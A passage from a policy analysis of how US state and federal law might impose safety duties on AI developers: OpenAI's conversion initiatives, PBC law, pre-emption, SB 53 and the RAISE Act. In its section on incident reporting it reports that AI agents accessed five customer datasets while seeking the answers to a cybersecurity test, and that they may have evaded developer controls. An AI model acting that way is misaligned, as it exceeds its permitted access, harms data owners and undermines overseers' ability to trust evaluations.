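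AB 501 had a serious flaw as a remedy because it made no exception for sales on good terms. The attorney general could not have let a charity sell its laboratory even at twice the fair price. Two states secured the 2025 agreements because they could offer OpenAI something in return for concessions, and a flat ban would have left them with nothing to offer. The bill also did nothing about PBCs, which can give up their legal form much more easily than charities can.

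### Reversing conversions, and duties that follow the assets

Poornima Ramarao, the mother of the late OpenAI employee Suchir Balaji, filed a ballot initiative in December 2025 that went further than AB 501. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) calls an anonymous group, sponsored it. The initiative would have created a Charitable Research Oversight Board for research nonprofits with over $1 billion in assets and a mission to benefit humanity or the public. Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* says the board could have reversed conversions to for-profit status, including any since 1 January 2024.

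That date would have covered OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025. It would also have meant undoing a deal that investors had relied on for at least a year before Californians could vote. The proposed board had to include a Nobel laureate and three people who had written, or who represented, proposals for how the covered organisations should fulfil their missions, so these three might have had to judge their own ideas.

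In January 2026, Ramarao replaced the draft with the *California Charitable Assets Protection Act* (Ramarao, 2026). The new version dropped the express power to reverse past conversions and was meant to keep the duties in force after them instead. Its findings state that charitable obligations attach to assets, "not merely to the corporate form of the trustee". The new board it proposed would have regulated research charities that had converted, the for-profit companies that came out of them, and anyone who had received more than $100 million of their assets.

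This approach addresses a gap that the legal advocates at Not For Private Gain pointed out to the two attorneys general in 2025. State oversight of the charitable mission covers only the nonprofit's board, so if that board has too little power over the company, the state does too.

Several provisions would have changed OpenAI's position a lot:

- Any agreement with the attorney general about a conversion became a statutory duty, with penalties of up to $5 million per violation. The memorandum OpenAI signed has none.
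- A nonprofit needed a court's approval, not just 21 days' notice, to give up control of its company.
- Three-quarters of the nonprofit's directors had to be independent of the company. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so it would have had to replace most of them.
- Any California resident could sue after 60 days' notice and keep between a quarter and a half of the penalties.

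The main obstacle to leaving was a "recapture fee" of at least the market value of all the charitable assets. A company would owe it for giving up the nonprofit's control without approval, for failing to repair a serious breach of its agreement, or for leaving California and no longer complying. The OpenAI Foundation's shares alone were worth about $130 billion when the company restructured. In the model above, a fee like this puts every nonprofit in the last column.

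Ramarao also treated advice on how to evade the measure as evasion, and made anyone who knowingly took part personally liable for the fee. In theory, a lawyer who wrote a memo on how to evade the measure could have owed $130 billion. Other parts were careless. The draft let one independent director sit on both boards, but defined an independent director as someone who did not sit on the company's board.

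Much of this may not have applied to OpenAI. Many of the provisions bound only companies that had agreed to them, and the attorney general was to require that agreement before approving a conversion. OpenAI had already completed its own. If a court struck down the rules for past conversions, the draft kept them in force for future ones. In *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), the California Legislative Analyst's Office also questioned whether the state and federal constitutions would allow every provision, and warned that companies might change their operations in California. It estimated the cost to the state at millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly more than $100 million.

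The coverage objection applies especially to this draft. OpenAI would have needed the board's approval for any material expansion of its AI capabilities, but the board would have had no power over Anthropic or Google. Ramarao did limit the board's standards to what was "reasonably necessary" to fulfil a company's own commitments, as a rule based on promises should. But for a company that had promised to benefit humanity, she defined safety and security to include environmental sustainability, fair distribution of wealth and the prevention of discrimination, which OpenAI would have struggled to recognize as what it had promised.

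The campaign needed as many signatures as Oldham's, by the same August deadline, according to the California Secretary of State. Ballotpedia reported that the campaign's website carried an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other wealthy people for money. Musk and Zuckerberg run competitors of OpenAI that the measure would not have covered. On 14 August, Hackeling (2026) notified county officials in *Initiative* that the petition had failed because the campaign had filed too few signatures.

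A legislature could also keep the duties in force for some years after a company gives up the PBC form. For Tamarack, they would have to last about 12 years before staying became the better choice. At a 10% discount rate, escaping a $30 million yearly duty forever is worth $300 million today, while leaving costs $100 million ($20 million at once and $80 million for the lost value of the form). If the duty continued for five years after Tamarack left, escaping it would still be worth about $186 million, so Tamarack would leave.

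Preventing existing companies from leaving a legal form makes new companies less likely to choose it. The founder in the earlier example preferred the PBC because it was easy to leave. If the duty lasted indefinitely, the founder would expect to lose $1 million a year from either form, and would choose an ordinary corporation instead.

### Putting public duties on every large company

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would deal with both objections by making the form compulsory. An American corporation with more than $1 billion in annual revenue would need a federal charter as a "United States corporation" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2018). Its directors would have to consider the interests of everyone with a stake in the company. Companies already above the threshold would have two years to obtain the charter (Warren, 2018).

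According to Common Dreams, employees would choose at least 40% of the directors, and political spending would need approval from 75% of stockholders and 75% of the board. The government could revoke a company's charter if it repeatedly and egregiously broke the law. Warren's main concern was inequality, not technology. *Warren Renews Fight for Economic Growth That Benefits Workers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024) argues that large companies serve stockholders too much, and that the richest tenth of households own around 93% of American-held shares.

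The bill would cover Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and none of them could avoid it by amending a state charter. A company could try to leave the country. The economist Jeffrey Miron objected, as the American Booksellers Association reported, that many would leave and their employees would lose their jobs, which would be worse for them than the low pay Warren complains about. A frontier developer would probably find leaving harder than Miron suggests, since it would have to move its researchers and might still need American customers and data centres.

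For AI, the duty itself is the greater weakness. Warren's proposal would apply something like Delaware's weak balancing duty to every large company, including supermarkets, but not to Tamarack, which has $300 million in revenue.

Employee directors might make more difference, but they wouldn't necessarily favour caution. Staff at AI companies often own a lot of stock, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the directors who had fired him.

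Warren reintroduced the bill in December 2024. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Warren, *Accountable Capitalism Act*), and that Congress ended three weeks later without passing it.

### Rewarding the form

A legislature could instead make the PBC form more attractive, for example by giving PBCs preference in state contracts for AI services or excusing them from some reporting. In the model, such a reward adds to *V*. If a preference in state contracts were worth $25 million a year to Tamarack, it would accept a duty costing up to $35 million, rather than $10 million, before changing form. It would therefore remain a PBC and accept the $30 million approval duty.

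But Basalt would also want the reward if it came without the duty. Its board could propose an amendment promising "useful AI for everyone", win a majority vote, and collect the $25 million without changing how the company tests its models. The state would then be paying only for a change in legal form, and customers could rely less on PBC status as a sign of care. Nonprofit hospitals illustrate this risk, since their tax exemption is worth billions of dollars a year but their charity care is hard to tell apart from that of for-profit hospitals.

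Lighter reporting seems a particularly bad reward because it would reduce what the public knows about the companies whose promises are already the hardest to check.

A label helps people identify careful companies only if careless ones find it too expensive to earn. Suppose the state gave its $25 million preference only to developers that let an outside team test each model before release and fixed the serious flaws it found. If this cost Tamarack $5 million a year, because it already did most of the work, and cost Basalt $40 million, Tamarack would apply and Basalt would not. Oldham's companion measure similarly offered faster approval to companies with better safeguards. But an ordinary corporation that tested as carefully as Tamarack would deserve the same preference, so the state would have no reason to ask about its charter.

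## Whether a state has the legal power to do this

A state that chose one of these duties would still need the legal power to impose it. Delaware would have the easier case, because it would be changing the terms of charters it grants. California would be regulating companies that work in San Francisco under Delaware charters, and long custom leaves much of what it might want to change to Delaware.

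### What the chartering state can do

Under the *internal affairs doctrine*, the state of incorporation sets the rules for relations among a company, its directors and its stockholders. Without the doctrine, a company might have to follow different rules for electing its board in California and New York. In *CTS v. Dynamics Corporation of America* (1987), the US Supreme Court relied on this authority when it upheld an Indiana law that restricted the voting rights of people buying control of Indiana companies.

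Delaware therefore has the clearest power to impose duties based on legal form, and could rewrite the duties of PBC directors more or less as it liked. It could bring back the two-thirds vote for dropping a public benefit, reserve board seats for people with no stake in the company, or let its attorney general sue to enforce the balancing duty. But it has a strong reason not to use this power, because company taxes and fees supply a large share of its budget, and a company that dislikes new rules can usually move its charter to Nevada or Texas by a majority vote of its stockholders.

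### What California can ask of a Delaware company

Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code applies parts of the state's corporate law to some companies chartered elsewhere. It applies to a company if more than half of its business is in California, under a formula based on property, payroll and sales, and Californians hold more than half of its voting shares. These parts include rules on how stockholders elect directors, the care directors must take and who votes on a merger.

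The best-known challenge to the rule that the state of incorporation governs a company's internal affairs arose from a merger that Examen, a Delaware company, had agreed to. Delaware law let all the stockholders vote together, and VantagePoint, an investment firm that opposed the deal, did not have enough votes to stop it. California law would have given the preferred stockholders a separate vote, and VantagePoint owned about 83% of the preferred stock. *Vantagepoint v. Examen Inc* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2005) applied Delaware law, so VantagePoint could not block the merger. The court added that the US Constitution requires applying the law of the state of incorporation in all but the rarest situations.

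The US Supreme Court has never gone that far, and California's courts have sometimes taken a different view. In *Wilson v. Louisiana-Pacific Resources* (1982), a California appeal court required a Utah company to use cumulative voting, which helps minority stockholders elect a director. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), another applied California law to a chief executive's claim that a Delaware company had dismissed him for raising concerns about possible wrongdoing. The outcome of a dispute over a duty based on legal form might therefore depend on which state's courts ruled first.

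Section 2115 would be little use against the largest PBC developers anyway, because it exempts companies listed on the main stock exchanges. Anthropic is now listed, and OpenAI Group would gain the exemption by listing.

California tested the internal affairs doctrine again in 2018, when it required listed companies headquartered there, including those chartered in other states, to put women on their boards. A 2020 law also required directors from underrepresented racial, ethnic and LGBT groups. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, argued that the doctrine prevented the first law from binding Delaware companies.

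Courts stopped these laws without deciding his point. Los Angeles trial judges struck down both in 2022 on equal protection grounds, and a federal judge ruled against the 2020 law in 2023, also because of how it classified people. A law reserving board seats for AI safety experts wouldn't have that defect, but it would raise the question those rulings left open.

### Which duties count as internal affairs

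A Delaware court described the limits of corporate law in *Brola v. Lundgren* in December 2025. The plaintiff argued that a director's alleged sexual harassment had breached his duty of loyalty to the company. According to Morris James' *Chancery dismisses loyalty claim* (2026), the court said that corporate law governs matters such as managing the company's assets and "oversight of enterprise level risks", not workplace disputes between individuals.

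A model that could help someone make a weapon is surely an enterprise-level risk, so a California rule on how a Delaware company's board must supervise safety might count as interference in the company's internal affairs. A rule on what the company must do before releasing the model probably wouldn't, just as a chemical company's Delaware charter doesn't exempt its California plants from California's pollution limits.

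| Duty California might impose on a Delaware PBC | Likely category | Decided or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Give preferred stockholders a separate vote on a merger | Internal affairs | Decided by Delaware's highest court in *VantagePoint* |
| Elect directors by cumulative voting | Disputed | A California court allowed it in *Wilson*; the reasoning in *VantagePoint* points the other way |
| Make directors put safety ahead of profit | Internal affairs | Settled in general, since directors' duties are at the core of the doctrine; untested for AI |
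| Reserve board seats for safety experts | Internal affairs | Inferred; the board diversity rulings did not settle it |
| Have outsiders test a model before release | Ordinary regulation | Inferred |
| Report safety incidents to the state | Ordinary regulation | Inferred |
| Tell the truth when advertising its mission | Ordinary regulation | Settled in general |

The parts of Initiative 25-0033's public benefit plan that cover testing, human oversight of AI systems and help for displaced workers look like ordinary regulation. The part about honouring the company's stated commitments is harder for California to defend, because a commission that rejected Tamarack's plan for giving too little weight to the public benefit would be replacing Delaware's balancing duty with its own.

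Courts might strike down the governance parts of such a measure and keep the rest. The California Legislative Analyst's Office warned that the initiative's fiscal effects depended partly on how much of it was valid under state and federal law.

A state could avoid most conflict with the internal affairs doctrine by using legal form only to decide which developers a law covers. For example, California could require any developer with a public benefit in its charter to let outsiders test its models before release. The doctrine concerns what a law regulates, and this one would regulate testing while leaving the board, the stockholders' votes and the directors' duties alone. No court has ruled on a law like this.

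California has a stronger legal basis for regulating nonprofits, since it already supervises some out-of-state charities. But a rule about who sits on a Delaware charity's board would be easier to challenge than a rule about what the charity does with its property.

### Commerce between the states

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily. A developer would argue that because it builds one model for the whole country, a delay in California would delay the model everywhere.

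Pork producers made a similar argument against Proposition 12, a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs bred in cruelly small enclosures. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or lose the market. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the law's effects outside California were not enough to strike it down. The producers had conceded that the law treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike.

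Rules on testing and incident reports would probably survive for the same reason, if they applied equally to companies from every state. The justices disagreed about when such a law might still burden commerce too much to be justified by its local benefits, so a developer with better evidence than the pork producers had could challenge the rules on that ground.

A requirement that the state approve financial transactions is more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block takeover offers, partly because Illinois had no interest in the internal affairs of companies chartered elsewhere. The commission proposed in 25-0033 would have overseen material financial transactions at companies mostly chartered in Delaware. California could defend its review of a charity's sale as protection of charitable assets,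 but it could not use that defense for reviewing an investment in Anthropic.

### Singling out a few companies

Equal protection is probably a weak objection to form-based duties, even though it seems unfair to cover Tamarack and not Basalt. Courts uphold ordinary economic rules that have any conceivable rational basis, a standard the Supreme Court stated in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), and a legislature may address a problem one part at a time. California could answer that PBCs invite the public's trust and should have to earn it. That reason only has to be rational, so the duties could survive even if the two companies' models are equally dangerous.

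Writing a rule for a single company is riskier. The Constitution forbids *bills of attainder*, laws that punish a particular person or company without a trial. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), a federal appeals court relied on this ban to strike down a New York law that stopped one utility from passing the costs of a nuclear plant's shutdown on to its customers. But in 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that singled out Richard Nixon's presidential papers, because it considered him "a legitimate class of one" and did not consider the law a punishment. A rule on how OpenAI must test future models would be much easier to defend than a law that fined it for its 2025 restructuring, which would look like punishment.

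Article II, section 12 of California's constitution also forbids a ballot initiative from naming or identifying a private corporation to have any power or duty. The state's Supreme Court relied on it in 1989 to strike down part of Proposition 103, an insurance measure. The official descriptions of 25-0033 named no company. A definition that other developers could come to meet would probably be allowed, but one that only OpenAI could ever meet might not be. Section 12 doesn't apply to ordinary bills, so legislators have more freedom than ballot campaigners.

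### Reports as compelled speech

Requiring a company to publish a report compels it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they offer. A count of safety incidents fits that description fairly well.

The First Amendment may prevent a state from requiring a public benefit corporation (PBC) to explain how its directors weighed humanity's interests against profit. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the reports would have made the companies take positions on controversial subjects. A PBC could make the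 same objection if a state required it to explain in writing whether an early release was good for humanity.

California would reply that the company chose to advertise its mission and that customers need to know what that mission means in practice. No court has ruled on this question. A legislator who wants the modest disclosure duty that suits PBCs best should therefore ask mainly for facts: what the testers found, when the directors saw the findings, what they decided and how they voted. The statement Delaware already requires is less open to legal challenge because it goes to stockholders, who own the company.

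### Takings and existing charters

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a rule can count as a taking if it restricts the property severely enough. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the kind of government action. A testing duty that costs Tamarack some sales would almost certainly not be a taking, because businesses expect regulation.

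Stockholders would have had a much better claim if the commission in 25-0033 could have directed all of a PBC's assets to the public benefit, because the state would have removed the financial interest they had paid for. A charity has no stockholders who could make that claim.

Existing companies could also object that the state had changed the terms of their charters. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court ruled that the college's charter was a contract and that New Hampshire could not rewrite it to take over the college. But Justice Joseph Story pointed out in the same case that a state could grant charters while reserving the power to amend them, and states soon did so. Section 394 of Delaware's corporation statute allows the legislature to amend the statute as it chooses and makes every amendment part of every corporation's charter.

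In *Looker v. Maynard* (1900), the Supreme Court let Michigan introduce cumulative voting at an existing company because the state had reserved the power to amend its corporation laws. Delaware could presumably add new duties for Anthropic's directors in the same way.

California did not grant Anthropic's charter, so it has no reserved power over the charter, but it can still regulate the business. Under the modern test, from *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), a law that substantially impairs a contract must be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate public purpose. A rule for future releases should meet that test. Undoing OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, after investors had relied on it, would be much harder to justify.

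### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Congress could still override a duty that survived all these challenges, because a valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws, though it had come close to considering several.

The first attempt was a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. Forty attorneys general opposed it in May, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. Supporters then tried to put a ban into the yearly defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta joined 36 attorneys general in opposing that too, and his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge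 Congress to Stand Up* (2025) lists Delaware's among them. California and Delaware, which had just negotiated with OpenAI, therefore both wanted to keep their powers. Congress dropped the provision in December.

Days later President Trump signed an executive order on national AI policy that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Letter opposing AI moratorium and proposed AI preemption executive order* (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025) criticised an earlier draft, which would have withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. An order like this can direct federal lawyers and agencies and make a state law expensive to keep, but a president can't repeal a state law. Federal agencies can pre-empt state law only where Congress has given them the authority.

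The Trump administration has continued to oppose state AI laws. A July proposal singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", although Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*). A statement of interest gives the government's view but doesn't bind the court. Neither state's law depended on a company's legal form.

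In Congress, the most developed proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

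Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had their own draft bill, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. By the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators would introduce a bill before the November election.

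The House bill lapses when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Any successor has to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). The attorneys general do not oppose federal rules as such, and 26 of them urged Congress in September to create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*).

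### Whether corporate or charity law would escape

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) is the best available guide to what a pre-emption clause might cover. Section 9 would stop a state from adopting or enforcing "any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in any of three areas: public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting.

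The section exempts "generally applicable" requirements "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". It also exempts laws protecting children, rules for people who use AI systems, and states' own purchases of AI. This is only a bill, so no court has interpreted its wording, and what follows is inference.

A state could not avoid the clause just by putting a duty in its corporate code, because the clause covers "any law" and its definition of a developer doesn't mention legal form. If Delaware required PBCs that train frontier models to publish their safety tests, the requirement would target developers and fall within the first subject area. The capability approvals in 25-0033 would probably fail too, at least for catastrophic risks, because the second area includes any requirement to get outside approval before training or releasing a model.

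Rules on governance and charitable property would be much more likely to survive. A Delaware law making every PBC publish its benefit statement would apply to Warby Parker as well as Anthropic. California could also require the attorney general's consent before any charity gives up control of a valuable subsidiary. Even a version limited to AI charities might survive, since control of a subsidiary is not one of the three subject areas. The duties most likely to survive are therefore those closest to traditional charity and corporate law, and those duties affect a model's safety only indirectly.

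A legislator might try to avoid the clause with a law that never mentions AI but covers only, for example, research charities with billions of dollars of computers. The Supreme Court rejected a similar approach in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017). Kentucky's courts had made a rule that didn't mention arbitration but in practice mainly affected arbitration agreements, which federal law protects. The case concerned a different statute, but a judge deciding whether a state law "targets" AI developers could reason the same way.

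It is also unclear whether the word "new" protects duties that already exist, such as those in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, which is already in force. If "new" doesn't protect SB 53, OpenAI can't count on it to preserve or end anything in the agreement. The agreement's subject protects it better, because most of its terms concern control of the company and a court might not regard the nonprofit's safety committee as an outside auditor.

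States could still use general business law under the bill, at least in principle. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under their laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which apply to any business that misleads the public (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). But if a state won and the judge ordered OpenAI to hire outside safety auditors, OpenAI could argue that the order imposed a new obligation on an AI developer, even though the law behind it did not.

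## Duties that apply whatever the legal form

California already requires the largest frontier developers to keep some of their safety promises, whether they are charities, PBCs or ordinary corporations. If laws like this work, legislators have much less reason to make safety duties depend on legal form.

### Making developers follow their own frameworks

SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A developer must count its affiliates' revenue too, so Google couldn't avoid these duties by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary.

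AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework explains how the developer manages *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that its model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and handles models that only its own staff use.

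SB 53 requires the developers it covers to comply with their own frameworks. Suppose Larkspur's framework promises that an outside team will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and Larkspur skips the test to beat a rival. SB 53 doesn't itself require the test, but the attorney general can sue for a penalty and only has to show that Larkspur didn't do what its framework promised. Under Delaware's PBC law, only a stockholder with enough shares could complain, and would have to show that no sensible board could have agreed to skip the test. An ordinary corporation with the same framework would face the same penalty under SB 53.

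Every large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer decides most of what the framework says. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before it passed, points out that the bill sets no particular standards. The law may therefore encourage vague frameworks, because it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to test "where appropriate" than a promise to test every model.

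Under SB 53, a developer can also change the terms of its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause commitments less than two months after the law took effect. If those commitments were part of its framework, the law required Anthropic to explain the change but could not have prevented it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Larkspur takes in about every 13 minutes. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 30% of a model's computing cost, according to Wharton's *SB 53*. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the maximum would have been $150 million. Legislators had cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

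Under the old threshold, Tamarack would have counted as a large developer. With $300 million in revenue, it only has to write a short report on each new model, report serious incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk, and give whistleblowers some protection. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so California would probably need another law to fine Tamarack for a misleading safety claim.

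### Incidents and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

It's unclear whether this duty covered the attack on Hugging Face. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. That is serious, but nobody has suggested that it killed anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows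 a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents may fit that description, though nearly every part of it is open to dispute in their case.

The gap comes partly from a late amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists better information on serious incidents among California's remaining needs. Near misses are probably the most useful incidents to report, since the state can learn from them before anyone dies.

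SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees for warning the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. A large developer must offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

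But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and is the first to notice that an agent has escaped might not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from coverage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it does not cover warnings about risks that break no law, a gap that the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter criticised.

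### New York's RAISE Act

New York has copied much of California's SB 53, and Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares SB 53 with the amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
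| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it "in detail" and follow it |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred |
| Whistleblower protection | For certain safety staff | None in the act |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
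| Who sues over a broken framework | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's new office can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, and large developers will pay its costs. A large developer must also file an ownership statement before it operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years or when ownership changes. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a listed company must name only owners of at least half. OpenAI Group would therefore name the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic, now listed, might name nobody, even though its founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters.

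This is the closest either law comes to asking who controls a developer. Neither asks what purpose is in its charter.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance", and the state would not confirm or deny an investigation. California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 by early December. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

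Bonta's November suit against OpenAI does not test SB 53, because he relied on general business law. The state accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies, but those may not be the framework that OpenAI published. One attraction of general business law is that it allows the court orders he is seeking, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties.

The suit also shows how hard it is to check a company's promises from outside. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is accurate, an attorney general with subpoena powers struggled to find out what happened inside a company after a famous incident. It would be even harder for him to discover a skipped safety test that had not become public. The independent audits that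 legislators removed from SB 53 would have helped uncover such lapses.

### Choosing companies by research spending

Training computation is an increasingly poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because developers can improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers, or train a smaller one on a stronger model's output. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company that does the research, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also published by the Carnegie Endowment. They would select companies by how much they spend on AI research and development, with an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year.

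One argument for placing duties on AI developers as companies is that many of the risks come from a developer's activities as a whole, not from the properties of one finished model. A company can guard its research secrets badly, or give an unreleased model too much access to the company's systems. Bank supervisors similarly look at whether a bank as a whole is sound, as well as at individual loans. Applying the duties only above a spending threshold also spares small companies, and a company can usually tell in advance whether it will cross the threshold.

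Ball and Ramakrishnan were less definite about the rest of the scheme. The duties could range from publishing safety practices to accepting outside inspection, and a legislature would still have to choose the regulator and the penalties. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, as Ziosi notes.)

The main objection is that a company can build a dangerous model cheaply. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said the final training run for its 2024 model V3 cost under $6 million, although its total research budget was certainly much larger. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future.

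Critics can also object that the threshold covers the wrong companies. A carmaker might spend $2 billion a year on self-driving software that could never help anyone make a weapon. Accountants would have some discretion over what counts as AI research, and two companies could split a project. A legislator can reduce these problems by combining spending with other tests, as Oldham did in his companion measure. But that makes the rule more complicated and brings back the model thresholds that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

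Even with these flaws, a company's spending is a better sign than its legal form of whether it could build the most dangerous models. If Tamarack spends $700 million a year on research and Basalt, the careless one, spends $1.2 billion, a $1 billion threshold covers only Basalt, while a rule based on legal form would cover only Tamarack. The entity-based approach also covers decisions made long before a release, which was the best argument for regulating the organisation.

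### When a broken promise is a deceptive practice

Consumer protection law has no AI threshold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that would affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

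Suppose Tamarack and Basalt both advertise that "independent experts test every model before release", then cancel the tests to save money and leave the claim on their websites. A drug company that chose either product because of the claim has been misled in the same way, and Basalt can't defend itself by arguing that its charter never mentioned safety.

Consumer law works much less well on grand promises. "Safe AI for the benefit of all" is so vague that a court might dismiss it as *puffery*, a boast that no reasonable customer relies on. The law also does little when a company openly changes its mind. If Basalt announces that it has stopped the tests, it is no longer deceiving new customers, however dangerous its next model is. Consumer law therefore protects people more from false statements about safety than from unsafe models.

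The FTC usually can't use its general power over deceptive practices to fine a company for a first violation. It can get an order against the company, then seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook came under an order in 2012 after settling charges over its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated that order.

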